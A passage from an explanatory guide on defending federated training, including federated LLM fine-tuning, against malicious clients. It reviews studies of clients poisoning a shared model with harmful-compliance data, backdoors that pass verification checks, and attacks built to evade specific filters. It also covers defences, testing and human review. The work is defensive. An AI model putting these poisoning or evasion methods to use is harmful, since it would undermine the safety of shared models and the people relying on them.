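If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they contain only 65,536. The pair is called an adapter.

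The adapters' small size has a drawback for the server, because the model's behaviour depends on the product BA, and many pairs of matrices give the same product. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. If one hospital sends B = 2 and A = 3, and another sends B = −2 and A = −3, both updates change the weight by 6. But a filter that compares the adapters directly would classify them as pointing in opposite directions, and averaging B and A separately gives 0 for each, which leaves the weight unchanged.

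Starting every client from the same adapter makes such extreme cases unlikely, but the average of the products still generally differs from the product of the averages. The server can avoid the problem by multiplying out each adapter first, but it then has to compare matrices as large as the model's original weight matrices. The average of three rank-8 products can also have a rank of up to 24, which is too high to fit in a rank-8 adapter.

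### Unsafe data in an ordinary-looking update

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) say they are the first to show that clients can undermine a model's safety by training on conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 across ten clients with 500 examples each. The server selected three clients in each of 100 rounds. Three of the ten clients trained on the harmful conversations, which contained no hidden trigger, and ran the normal training program.

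The researchers then sent the model harmful requests and measured the share of safe replies, first by searching the replies for fixed phrases and separately by using a second language model as a judge. They also scored the model's helpfulness on ordinary questions, out of 10. The table shows the results when the honest clients used conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection.

| | Safe replies, phrase check | Safe replies, judge | Helpfulness |
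|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 83% | 66% | 4.19 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 50% | 26% | 4.14 |
| Attack, median | 49% | 24% | 3.88 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 46% | 26% | 4.20 |
| Attack, Krum | 55% | 28% | 4.16 |
| Attack, DnC | 56% | 25% | 4.00 |
| Attack, FoolsGold | 47% | 25% | 3.95 |

With plain averaging, the attack hardly affected helpfulness, so an operator who tested only ordinary questions would not have noticed it. Ye and colleagues explain that training on harmful requests and training on ordinary ones both teach the model to answer directly and in detail instead of refusing, so the updates look alike. In a test with four malicious clients out of ten, the malicious updates did not form a separate group when compared by similarity, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

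According to the abstract, existing defences improved safety by at most 4 percentage points, but the paper's results include larger gains. In one setting, DnC raised the phrase-check score from 31% to 46%, still far below the 79% without an attack.

The main experiment was also unusually hard for filters. When the server draws three clients from a pool of ten that includes three malicious ones, malicious clients are the majority in 18% of rounds. A filter that relies on an honest majority can't be expected to work in those rounds, and Krum's proof doesn't cover even one malicious client out of three. However, Krum and DnC also did little in tests with 50 and 100 clients, raising the judge's score by at most six points.

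Even a perfect filter against attackers could not have improved on the results without any attack, when the judge rated 66% of replies safe, and only 43% when the honest clients used another collection, WildChat.

### A probe trained on known examples

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise adapters that learned from harmful conversations. The probe uses the changes to B in the model's first layer. It scales them to a length of 1 and calculates

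s = σ(a · x + c)

where x is the list of scaled changes, a and c are values that the probe learned beforehand, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious. The server gives suspicious clients less weight, and it skips the round if the average weight is too low. Skipping helps when most of the clients drawn are malicious.

The researchers tested three versions. One scores the adapter after each of the client's ten training steps, another scores only the final adapter, and the third has the client train a separate adapter just for scoring. The next table gives the judge's safety scores for two models released in 2024, with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data. In the rows with an attack, three of the ten clients were malicious.

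| | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76% | 96% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 15% | 44% |
| Attack, Multi-Krum | 21% | 59% |
| Attack, FLAME | 18% | 61% |
| Attack, DnC | 17% | 67% |
| Probe on every step | 76% | 58% |
| Probe on final adapter | 66% | 57% |
| Probe on separate adapter | 77% | 97% |

On Llama, all three versions did far better than the older filters. On Qwen, the first two did worse than DnC in this test, although they beat it with the other three combinations of honest and harmful data. The separate adapter returned both models to the safety level they had without an attack. With half of the clients malicious, Llama still scored 75%.

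The separate adapter gives reliable scores only if the client trains it on the same data as its real adapter, and the server can't verify this. The separate adapter also doubles the memory needed.

When 30% of clients were malicious, the probe on the final adapter wrongly flagged 7.5% of honest updates. The published percentages are consistent with only 60 decisions, from three clients in each of the first 20 rounds, so the 7.5% is three of 40 honest updates. The probe on the separate adapter flagged none of the 40, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

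The first two versions become less accurate as the shared model changes, so the server stops adjusting their weights after round 20. A client that starts using unsafe data in round 21 therefore keeps its earlier weight.

Before training starts, the operator needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless adapters, made with the settings the clients will use. All clients must start from the same adapter, and each new base model will probably need a new probe. Tao and colleagues made their examples from the same four collections of conversations they used in the tests. The results are strong evidence that the probe detects familiar kinds of harmful data, but the hospitals would also need to know whether it detects dangerous medical advice it was not trained on.

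### Reading the normalisation layers

FedLNS, a method from August 2026, needs no labelled examples. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, look only at the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a language model and contain a small share of its parameters. The server works as follows:

1. It stores the latest changes that each client made to these layers, including clients from earlier rounds.
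2. For each parameter, it finds the median and the MAD of the stored changes, and measures how many MADs each current client is from the median.
3. It tests whether the current clients fit better as one group or as two.
4. If one group fits better, it accepts everyone. Otherwise, it keeps the group closer to the stored medians and averages that group's full updates.

Using records from earlier rounds helps when most of the clients in a round happen to be malicious. In the experiments, the server drew 20 of 200 clients per round. If 40% of all clients are malicious, they form a majority in roughly one round in nine but remain a minority in the stored records. The server doesn't change the model until it has records from 100 clients, which takes about seven rounds.

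Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better. The table shows results for two of the three small models they trained, using data that differed between clients.

| Method | GPT-style, no attack | GPT-style, 40% malicious | BERT-style, no attack | BERT-style, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,211 | 1,596 | 576 | 732 |
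| Multi-Krum | 1,225 | 1,580 | 691 | 804 |
| FLAME | 1,360 | 1,638 | 710 | 964 |
| FedLNS | 1,226 | 1,287 | 644 | 658 |

FedLNS performed best under attack. Without an attack, its perplexity on the BERT-style model was 12% higher than with plain averaging, possibly because it excluded honest clients. That difference is uncertain because FedLNS had a perplexity of 577 when 10% of clients were malicious.

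The malicious clients in these tests trained the model to predict random words. This makes a model worse overall, so the results don't show whether FedLNS can detect a client that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a perplexity above 1,200 means they had learned little.

FedLNS requires that clients keep the same identity between rounds and that fewer than half of them be malicious. Li and colleagues exclude from their threat model attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers. The method also doesn't suit ordinary LoRA training, which normally leaves those layers unchanged. The hospitals would have to train those layers too, so that the server had changes to compare.

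### Testing and repairing the combined model

The server can test safety directly by sending the model harmful requests, much as it would test accuracy with a reference dataset. Suppose the shared model replies safely to 450 of 500 harmful requests, but to only 400 after the server adds one hospital's adapter. This drop is too large to be chance, and the operator knows which hospital to ask about it.

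Testing all twenty adapters this way would require 10,000 replies per round, and a person or a program would have to judge them. Testing only the combined model requires 500 replies and works with secure aggregation, but it doesn't show which hospital caused a problem.

The share of replies rated safe can depend heavily on the rating method. For one model that Ye and colleagues tested, the phrase check rated 57% of replies safe, while the judge model rated 17.5% safe. An operator should therefore use more than one automatic measure and have people read a sample of the replies.

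If the combined model does badly, the server can re-align it by training it further on examples of safe behaviour. Ye and colleagues did this after the last round, using 1,000 examples and 500 training steps. Some examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and others paired ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the model useful. The examples came from an existing dataset, another language model, or the damaged model itself, whose prompt included a safety reminder when it generated refusals.

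| Source of the examples | LMSYS-Chat, judge | LMSYS-Chat, helpfulness | WildChat, judge | WildChat, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-alignment | 26% | 4.14 | 12% | 4.54 |
| Existing dataset | 44% | 4.11 | 18% | 4.85 |
| Another model | 84% | 4.23 | 82% | 4.33 |
| The damaged model | 73% | 3.73 | 58% | 4.39 |

By the judge's scores, re-alignment with examples from either model made the attacked model safer than the same model trained without an attack or re-alignment. By the phrase check, re-alignment always improved the attacked model, but made it safer than the model trained without an attack in only one of the four cases. Re-alignment can also correct unsafe behaviour learned from honest clients, which removing attackers can't do. The hospitals should therefore plan to re-align their assistant whether or not they filter updates.

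Re-alignment doesn't remove the source of the problem, so further rounds with the same clients could undo it. The tests also didn't cover hidden triggers, and the helpfulness score doesn't show whether the model now refuses legitimate requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about what dose of a painkiller is fatal.

### Who decides what counts as unsafe

In these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as safe by choosing the examples and the judge model. A federation has to make those choices itself, and its members may disagree for good reasons.

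Honest members may disagree about what is unsafe because their laws differ. In the Netherlands, a doctor may end a patient's life at the patient's request under strict conditions, while in many other countries this is a crime. A Dutch hospital could therefore have conversations about the drugs involved that another member would call unsafe. Members may also serve different purposes. A poison centre needs detailed answers about toxic doses that a general patient helpline might refuse to give. A judge model trained mainly on English may also misread a refusal, or miss a harmful answer, in another language.

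People from each country should help write and translate a short list of requests that the assistant must refuse everywhere. If the server's operator decided alone what to refuse, it could label a member's lawful work as an attack. A majority vote could do the same when only one hospital works under a certain law or in a certain language. Each hospital can then train a second adapter for its own rules. Because that adapter could weaken the shared refusals, the hospital should repeat the common safety test after adding it.

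### Training with strangers' computers

Some projects train a language model from scratch on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. The operator assigns the contributors public text to train on, so a validator can check their work against known data. A server can't do this when the training data is a hospital's private records. The validator also has to prevent people from collecting payment for work they didn't do.

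Gauntlet, a system from the company Templar, scores each contribution by how much it reduces the model's loss. It runs on Bittensor, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) describes as a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing machine-learning models and evaluating those of others. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain, the validator applies a small part of an update to the current model and calculates

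score = L(w) − L(w + βΔ)

where L is the loss on a random sample of text, w is the current model, Δ is the update and β is a small number. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003.

These scores varied a lot from round to round, and the validator had time to score only five contributors per round. It therefore ranked the five and used the ranks to adjust each contributor's long-term rating, which works like a chess rating.

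A contributor could still get a good rating by copying another contributor's update. To detect this, the validator assigns each contributor different text and checks whether that contributor's update helps more on the assigned text than on other text. It records +1 if so and −1 if not, and keeps a running average. A copier's average should be close to 0. The final score is the rating multiplied by this average, so a copier's score should also be low.

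The validator also runs quick checks for late updates, wrong formats and models that are out of sync. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so five in a row reduce it to about 24% of its starting value. The system then scales the updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors to the same length and averages them.

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. On three standard tests, the model did about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. However, contributors could use more text than the validator assigned, so the exact training data is unknown. The researchers could only estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

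The researchers acknowledge that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour and that a contributor can send one bad update before its score falls. Scaling every update to the same length limits the damage from any one update. Control was also more centralised than the open membership suggests, because the validator with the most tokens at stake chose the 15 contributors.

### Recomputing the work

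A validator can also repeat some of the work and compare the results. If it recomputes a random 5% of training steps, its chance of catching someone is 40% if they fake ten steps and 92% if they fake 50. Random checks are good at catching people who routinely skip work, but they would miss a single harmful step 95% of the time.

*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, uses refereed delegation. Several trainers run the same job, and a referee intervenes if their results differ. In this kind of scheme, the referee finds the first step on which the trainers disagree and recomputes only that step. Finding it in a job of 1,000 steps takes about ten comparisons if the referee repeatedly halves the disputed stretch.

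This requires honest trainers to get exactly the same result, which is difficult because computers round numbers. A computer adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can get a slightly different total depending on which two it adds first. Verde includes a software library, RepOps, that makes the calculations reproducible.

At least one trainer must be honest. If all collude, or all use the same faulty data centre, their results may agree and the referee will have no dispute to settle. *Verde* leaves open how to recruit enough independent trainers and how to pay them for the duplicated work. Exact recomputation also rules out the improvements that Gauntlet rewards, such as training on extra text.

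### Fingerprints of intermediate values

Contributors may also run a model to produce text, such as answers for a later round of training. The validator then needs to know that they used the agreed model and not a smaller one that takes less computing.

*TOPLOC* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, checks this with a short proof. While the model runs, the contributor records the largest values from one of the model's internal layers, along with their positions, and encodes both in the proof. The validator recalculates the values and compares them with the proof.

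The validator's numbers don't have to match the proof exactly. Computers store these numbers in a form similar to scientific notation, so the validator can compare the power and the leading digits separately. If the proof contains 3.10 × 10² and the validator gets 3.11 × 10², the difference could come from rounding, while 3.10 × 10⁴ would be a serious mismatch. The validator accepts the proof if the number of mismatched powers and the typical difference in the digits are both below set limits. With looser limits, it can accept proofs from more kinds of hardware, but it may also accept a slightly altered model.

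A zero-knowledge proof could confirm a calculation without anyone repeating it, but *Verde* describes full verification of training as computationally demanding and presents its own method as a compromise.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes an open run that used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper calls it the largest collaborative training run over the internet so far. It compares the run with two earlier internet runs, which trained models with 10 billion and 40 billion parameters and accepted only approved participants.

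At least 70 contributors took part, each expected to have eight or more high-end Nvidia B200 processors. This requirement makes it expensive for one party to pose as many contributors. The number may be higher because the accounts can change owners.

On average, the system used updates from 16.9 of the 24.4 active contributors in a round, leaving out about 31%. That share doesn't measure how many were bad, because the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and deliberately kept some contributors in reserve. The limit probably doesn't explain all the exclusions, since an average round left about three of the 20 places empty. The published averages don't separate copied work, poor work and good work that wasn't needed, or show how many honest contributors Gauntlet wrongly excluded.

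The finished model performed about as well on several standard tests as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023. This is good evidence that strangers can train a working model together, though one well behind the best models of 2026.

### Correct work can still produce an unsafe model

A contributor can pass all of these checks while helping to train an unsafe model. Recomputation shows that trainers followed the agreed procedure, but if the agreed text teaches harmful behaviour, following the procedure produces a harmful model. A matching TOPLOC fingerprint is evidence that a contributor ran the agreed model, but a model with a backdoor can also produce a matching fingerprint.

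Gauntlet's loss score comes closer to measuring quality, but it only reflects how well the model predicts ordinary text. An update could improve those predictions and also plant a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the sampled text. In an average round, a contributor to Covenant-72B had about a seventeenth of the weight, slightly more than each of twenty equally weighted hospitals would have. The operator also knows much less about a stranger than about a licensed hospital.

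The tests that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. None measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. But the developers released the final model and copies saved earlier in training, so other people can run safety tests and look for when a problem first appeared.

They also did the last stage outside the open network, fine-tuning the model on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and other examples. A known team could add safety tests and re-alignment at that stage without changing how strangers contribute. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this would make the model less likely to comply with harmful requests, but they don't show whether it would remove a backdoor planted earlier in training.

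## Testing a filter before relying on it

Published results can help an operator choose a filter, but they come from different clients and data, and often involve a different kind of attacker. The operator should therefore test the filter in a simulation of its own federation, and then on live rounds, before letting it exclude any clients.

### Setting the limits first

The people who run the federation should decide what counts as a pass before they see any results, because it is easy to excuse a bad result after months of work on a filter. The twenty hospitals might agree on limits like these (the numbers are invented):

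| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | no hospital loses more than 1 point compared with training without the filter |
| Accuracy under an untargeted attack | no hospital loses more than 3 points |
| Attack success rate | at most 5 points above a clean model's |
| False exclusion | under 2% of rounds for every hospital |

Each limit applies separately to every hospital and every attack, so a good average can't make up for one failure. The hospitals should also agree on what happens if the filter fails the test. They might use the trimmed mean without a filter until a new version passes.

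### Tests in a simulation

The operator doesn't have the hospitals' X-rays, but it can divide public collections among twenty simulated hospitals and give one of them mostly images of children. The first test has no attackers, so every exclusion is a false exclusion and easy to count. The operator trains the model several times with the filter and several times without it, and compares the accuracy at each hospital.

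The next test repeats this with data that differ more between hospitals, and its result also depends on how the testers divide the data. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, tested the trimmed mean on pictures of clothing, using two common ways of making clients' data uneven. At the most uneven setting of each, the same attack lowered accuracy from 84% to 75% with the first method and from 86% to 59% with the second. The first method produces groups of clients with similar data, while the second spreads honest updates more widely, so harmful ones can go undetected among them. Neither is sure to produce a single very unusual client, so the operator has to add the children's hospital deliberately.

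The testers add attacks only after this. These should include untargeted attacks and backdoors, some of them on rare kinds of image. The testers should also simulate the honest faults listed in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, such as preprocessing bugs and wrong labels.

The share of malicious clients in a test should match the threat statement. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by more than 300,000 Stack Overflow users. An untargeted attack by 20% of clients did serious damage under plain averaging, but an attack of that size would require about 60,000 hijacked devices. With less than 2% of clients malicious, the attack had no effect. A test at 20% could persuade an operator to adopt an unnecessary filter.

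The final attacks should come from testers who know the filter, including its threshold, and can retry after each failure. Khan and colleagues designed such an attack for FLDetector, a filter that predicts each client's next update. FLDetector missed malicious clients in all but one of the combinations they tried, and it also removed many honest clients.

For every attack, the testers record the model's accuracy, the attack success rate and how often the filter excludes each honest client. Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. For example, a filter that never excludes anyone has no false exclusions, but it also lets every malicious update through. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the average attack success rate and how much it varies late in training, because the rate can change sharply from round to round.

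### The FLPoison benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison, a benchmark that compares 17 defences under the same conditions, and ran 15 attacks against each. Eight were model-poisoning attacks, and seven corrupted training data, in some cases altering the updates as well. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Clients held either similar or different data, and trained either for one short step per round or for longer. This gives 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 settings.

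The table shows averages over both kinds of data and both lengths of training. The first two columns give the model's accuracy under model poisoning, and the last two give the success rate of the data-poisoning attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
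| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 74.1% | 59.8% |
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
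| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

An operator who chooses a filter by a single test result could be badly wrong about how it performs in other tests. Without an attack, the defences averaged 95.1% accuracy on digits and 71.2% on photographs. Against model poisoning on digits, six of the 17 defences did worse than plain averaging, including Krum, one of the best known. On photographs, however, Krum was three points better than plain averaging and stopped most of the data-poisoning attacks. FLTrust had the highest accuracy on both tasks, yet data-poisoning attacks still succeeded against it almost half the time on photographs.

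The attacks varied just as much. One that spreads small changes over many parameters lowered the average accuracy on digits from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on photographs only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop on photographs to a strength setting that was too low for them. Random noise, one of the simplest attacks, lowered accuracy on photographs to 50.3%. A test should therefore include simple attacks as well as one designed for the filter.

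Most defences did much worse when clients held different data. These are accuracies on digits under model poisoning, averaged over the two lengths of training:

| Defence | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% |
| DnC | 96% | 70% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% |
| Median | 89% | 56% |
| Plain average | 73% | 52% |
| Krum | 71% | 46% |

Without an attack, accuracy on the different data averaged about 93%, so the variation in data alone explains little of the loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence for such data is robust against either kind of poisoning, but their own results for photographs are more favourable. With different data and longer training, Multi-Krum kept accuracy at 71.5% under model poisoning, compared with 56.8% for plain averaging, and held the success rate of data poisoning to 8.2%, compared with 55.8%.

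The benchmark covers only small image models, and every client takes part in every round, which is realistic for hospitals but not for phones. FLTrust had a reference dataset that matched the clients' data, so its 92.0% is close to a best case. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a skewed reference dataset could remove FLTrust's protection entirely. One of the 15 attacks was designed to get past Krum, but none was designed to get past FLTrust, DnC or FLAME.

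More recent comparisons don't replace this ranking. Chen and colleagues' 2026 study tests attacks only against plain averaging, and Shome and Eiers left backdoors out of their September 2026 comparison of CRAFT with six other methods.

### Combining two kinds of defence

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that many defences fail because they cover only part of the range of possible backdoors. Filters and robust aggregation rules work best when the average malicious update is far from the average honest one. When the two are close, the backdoor has changed the shared model only a little, and fine-tuning the model on a small clean dataset works best.

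Suppose a filter stops every backdoor with δ above 5, and fine-tuning removes every one with δ below 3. An attacker can still succeed with a δ between 3 and 5. If fine-tuning removed every backdoor with δ below 6, the two defences together would stop them all.

Fenaux and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Their attackers knew the defence and its settings, and saw every honest update before sending their own. They counted a defence as broken once the attack success rate passed 50%. One malicious client was enough to break fine-tuning alone. The next table shows how many malicious clients were needed to break other defences, first without fine-tuning and then, in the last two columns, with it.

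| First defence | Alone | With fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | not broken by 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | not broken by 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | not broken by 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Multi-Metrics filters updates by combining three measures of how far apart they are. Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of those averages. A version that repeats the grouping several times also failed against two malicious clients, which left three of the six combinations working. Those three also worked on digits and on photographs divided unevenly between clients.

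"Held" is generous, however. At an attack success rate of 35.5%, about 71 of 200 X-rays with the trigger would get the attacker's answer, far above the hospitals' limit. Fenaux and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary accuracy as minimal, but the three successful combinations were 5 to 10 percentage points below the 84.6% of an undefended model under the same number of attackers.

Fenaux and colleagues tested the combinations using attacks designed for the first defence. They argue that the best attack on that defence is also the best on the combination, but they haven't shown that their attacks were the best possible. A new attack aimed at the combination might succeed. They also say their attacks break 13 existing defences, although their experiments cover only seven.

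For the federation of twenty hospitals, this attacker is stronger than the threat statement assumes, because no hospital sees the others' updates. The combinations also need clean data. In the experiments, the server had 2,000 images from the same distribution as the clients' data, slightly fewer than an average client had. If the hospitals can collect suitable X-rays, fine-tuning is worth testing. They need to test it together with a filter, since fine-tuning didn't increase the number of attackers needed to break median of means.

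### Common faults in published tests

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences. About 40% tested only against simple attacks that were not adapted to the defence, and about half gave all clients similar data. Around 30% tested only on MNIST, and 4% reported results for individual clients.

The choice of test data can decide the outcome. FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST without removing an honest one, but it missed every malicious client on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting. With the trimmed mean and 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than a point on MNIST and by as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10.

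A slow training method can make a defence look more useful than it is. In the original test of FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, training on MNIST took 2,000 rounds and the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues used federated averaging, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%, so FedRecover had little damage to repair.

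Another mistake is to tune a filter on the same attack that is later used to test it. Suppose honest updates score up to 4 and the test attack scores 5. A threshold of 4.5 separates them perfectly, but a different attack that scores 3.5 will pass. Testers should hold back some attacks for the final test, and people who didn't choose the threshold should design those attacks. If the filter fails and its developers change it, the next final test should use new attacks.

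Averages can also hide a complete failure. If a ten-class model has 95% accuracy under seven attacks and 10% under an eighth, which is no better than guessing, its average is 84.4%, higher than DnC's average on digits in FLPoison. Averaging repeated runs can also hide a failure, as in the simulation by Tertulino and colleagues, where one run in three collapsed. Testers should publish results for the worst attack, the worst run and the client the model serves worst next to every average.

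### Running the filter live without letting it act

A filter that passes in simulation can still fail on real updates, so the next step is to have it score live updates without excluding any. The server records which updates the filter would have excluded, but still combines them using its existing rule. If the filter would have excluded the children's hospital in nine rounds out of ten, the operator finds out before any of the hospital's updates are left out of training.

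The server can also copy a round of updates, replace one update in the copy with a harmful one that the testers made, and check whether the filter flags it. The server then deletes the copy, so the harmful update never reaches the shared model.

An update flagged during the live trial may be harmful, or the filter may have made a mistake. Staff usually can't find out which when the update came from a phone, so false exclusions of phones are easier to count in a simulation. If secure aggregation hides individual updates, the filter has to run inside the privacy protocol, and the operator can record only what the protocol reveals.

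A live trial can underestimate how often the filter would exclude the same hospital. The filter has no effect during the trial, so the children's hospital keeps contributing to the model. Once the filter excludes it, the model may fit children less well, and the hospital's next update may then look even more unusual. To check for this, the operator can train a second copy of the model with the filter switched on. That doubles the hospitals' training work, so it makes sense only for a filter that has passed the earlier tests.

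### What 300 clean decisions prove

Suppose the filter makes 300 decisions about honest updates and excludes none of them. If its true false-exclusion rate were 1% and the decisions were independent, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. The result therefore supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without a false exclusion. A single false exclusion among the 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

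Twenty hospitals produce 300 decisions in only 15 rounds, and those decisions aren't independent. Each hospital has much the same patients and scanners every time, so a filter that accepts its update once will probably accept the next one. In the extreme case, the filter always makes the same decision about a given hospital, and the trial has tested 20 hospitals instead of 300 updates. The upper limit is then

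1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

The filter could wrongly exclude up to about one in seven similar hospitals. If the correlation between decisions about the same hospital is 0.5, the 300 decisions provide roughly as much information as 300 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 37.5 independent ones, and the limit is about 8%.

The evidence about any single hospital is weaker still. Even if the children's hospital's 15 rounds were independent, having no exclusions in them would support only a false-exclusion rate below 18%. To support the agreed limit of 2%, each hospital would need about 150 rounds without a false exclusion, or 3,000 decisions for all twenty. Those rounds would still reveal little about a hospital that joins later or replaces its scanners, so the operator should repeat the trial after such a change.

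## What people decide and what they can see

Even a filter that has passed its trial will sometimes flag an honest hospital, so the members need to agree in advance who handles these cases. Flags can be handled automatically when a mistake makes one hospital miss one training round and is easy to undo. People should decide when a mistake would have lasting effects, or when the decision depends on something the server has no record of, such as a new scanner.

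### Who makes each decision

For the federation of twenty hospitals, this gives the following division:

| Decision | Made by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a malformed update | software | the server can't use it, whatever caused the fault |
| Clip long updates | software | the same limit applies to everyone, so the server doesn't have to suspect anyone |
| Hold an outlier for one round | software | people can't investigate before the round ends, and the hospital can try again in the next |
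| Set the thresholds | people | a threshold weighs harm to some patients against harm to others |
| Judge a hospital that the filter keeps flagging | people | the explanation is usually at the hospital |
| Exclude or readmit a member | people | exclusion can remove a whole group of patients from the training data |
| Approve a model for release | people | someone has to answer for its effect on patients |

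An automatic hold needs a time limit. If the server holds the same hospital's update in every round, it has excluded that hospital without anyone deciding to. The members could agree that after three flags in a row, the case goes to two reviewers from different hospitals.

When the clients are phones, the operator has nobody to ask about a suspicious update, so software has to make all the decisions about individual clients. People still set the thresholds and approve the model.

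Companies that train on phones already check models before release. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the usual process as manual quality checks, a live comparison in which some devices run the new model and others the old one, and a gradual rollout that the company can reverse. Google also checks training tasks before they start. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, its server accepts a task only if the code has passed peer review and its tests have passed in simulation. Hospitals could run a new classifier alongside the old one for a month, without showing doctors the new one's answers. These checks are good at finding a model that has become worse overall, but they would miss a backdoor if its trigger never appeared during the trial.

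### Three flags in a row

Suppose the filter flags any update that scores above 3. Updates from the children's hospital score between 2.5 and 2.9 for forty rounds, then 3.4, 3.6 and 3.5 in the next three. The server holds all three updates and alerts the reviewers.

Three flags in a row are very unlikely to be random. If the filter flagged 2% of honest updates independently, the chance of three in a row would be 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Something has probably caused the flags, but the cause could be innocent, such as the age of the patients. The reviewers can collect four kinds of evidence without seeing any X-rays.

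The reviewers start with the score history. The jump after round 40 suggests something changed at the hospital. If the score had been above 3 from the beginning, the patients' age would be a more likely cause. If ten hospitals' scores had jumped together, the reviewers would need to check the filter and its reference dataset first.

Next, they compare accuracy by site. Each hospital tests the shared model on images it keeps out of training and reports the result. Nineteen hospitals report no change, but at the children's hospital accuracy has fallen from 86% to 82%. The cause may be three rounds of training without that hospital's updates, or its new images may be faulty. An intruder at the hospital could also have falsified the figure. They have reason to act quickly, but they can't tell from this figure what is wrong.

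The reviewers then ask the hospital's staff to repeat the last round of training on a computer they have checked, with the same starting model, data and settings. A very different result would suggest that someone had altered the original update or the training program, which the hospital's security team should investigate. Here the two updates nearly match, so the cause is probably in the data. Staff repeat the training without the 600 images added since round 40, and the score falls to 2.7. They open some of the 600 and see that a new scanner's software has swapped black and white.

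Finally, the server tests the model with and without the hospital's update on 400 labelled X-rays of children:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Without the hospital's update | 328 |
| With the original update | 316 |
| With the update from the rerun without the 600 images | 340 |

Each update changes 30 of the model's 400 answers. If those changes were random, the number of correct answers would typically move by five or six, so a difference of 12 is probably not due to chance. The original update harms the model and the corrected one helps it.

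The reviewers can therefore readmit the hospital at full weight once it has fixed the images. Other findings would support other decisions:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The score was always high, and the update helps on children's X-rays | accept it, and adjust the filter for this hospital |
| The staff find a fault in the data or software | hold updates until they fix it |
| Nobody finds a cause, and the tests show no harm | accept the update with a tight limit on its length, and keep watching |
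| The update harms the model, and a rerun gives a different update | exclude the hospital for now and look for an intruder |

If the server had no labelled X-rays of children, the last test could show only that the update did not worsen results for adults. The reviewers would then have to rely more on the hospital's staff.

### Faulty data in a real medical federation

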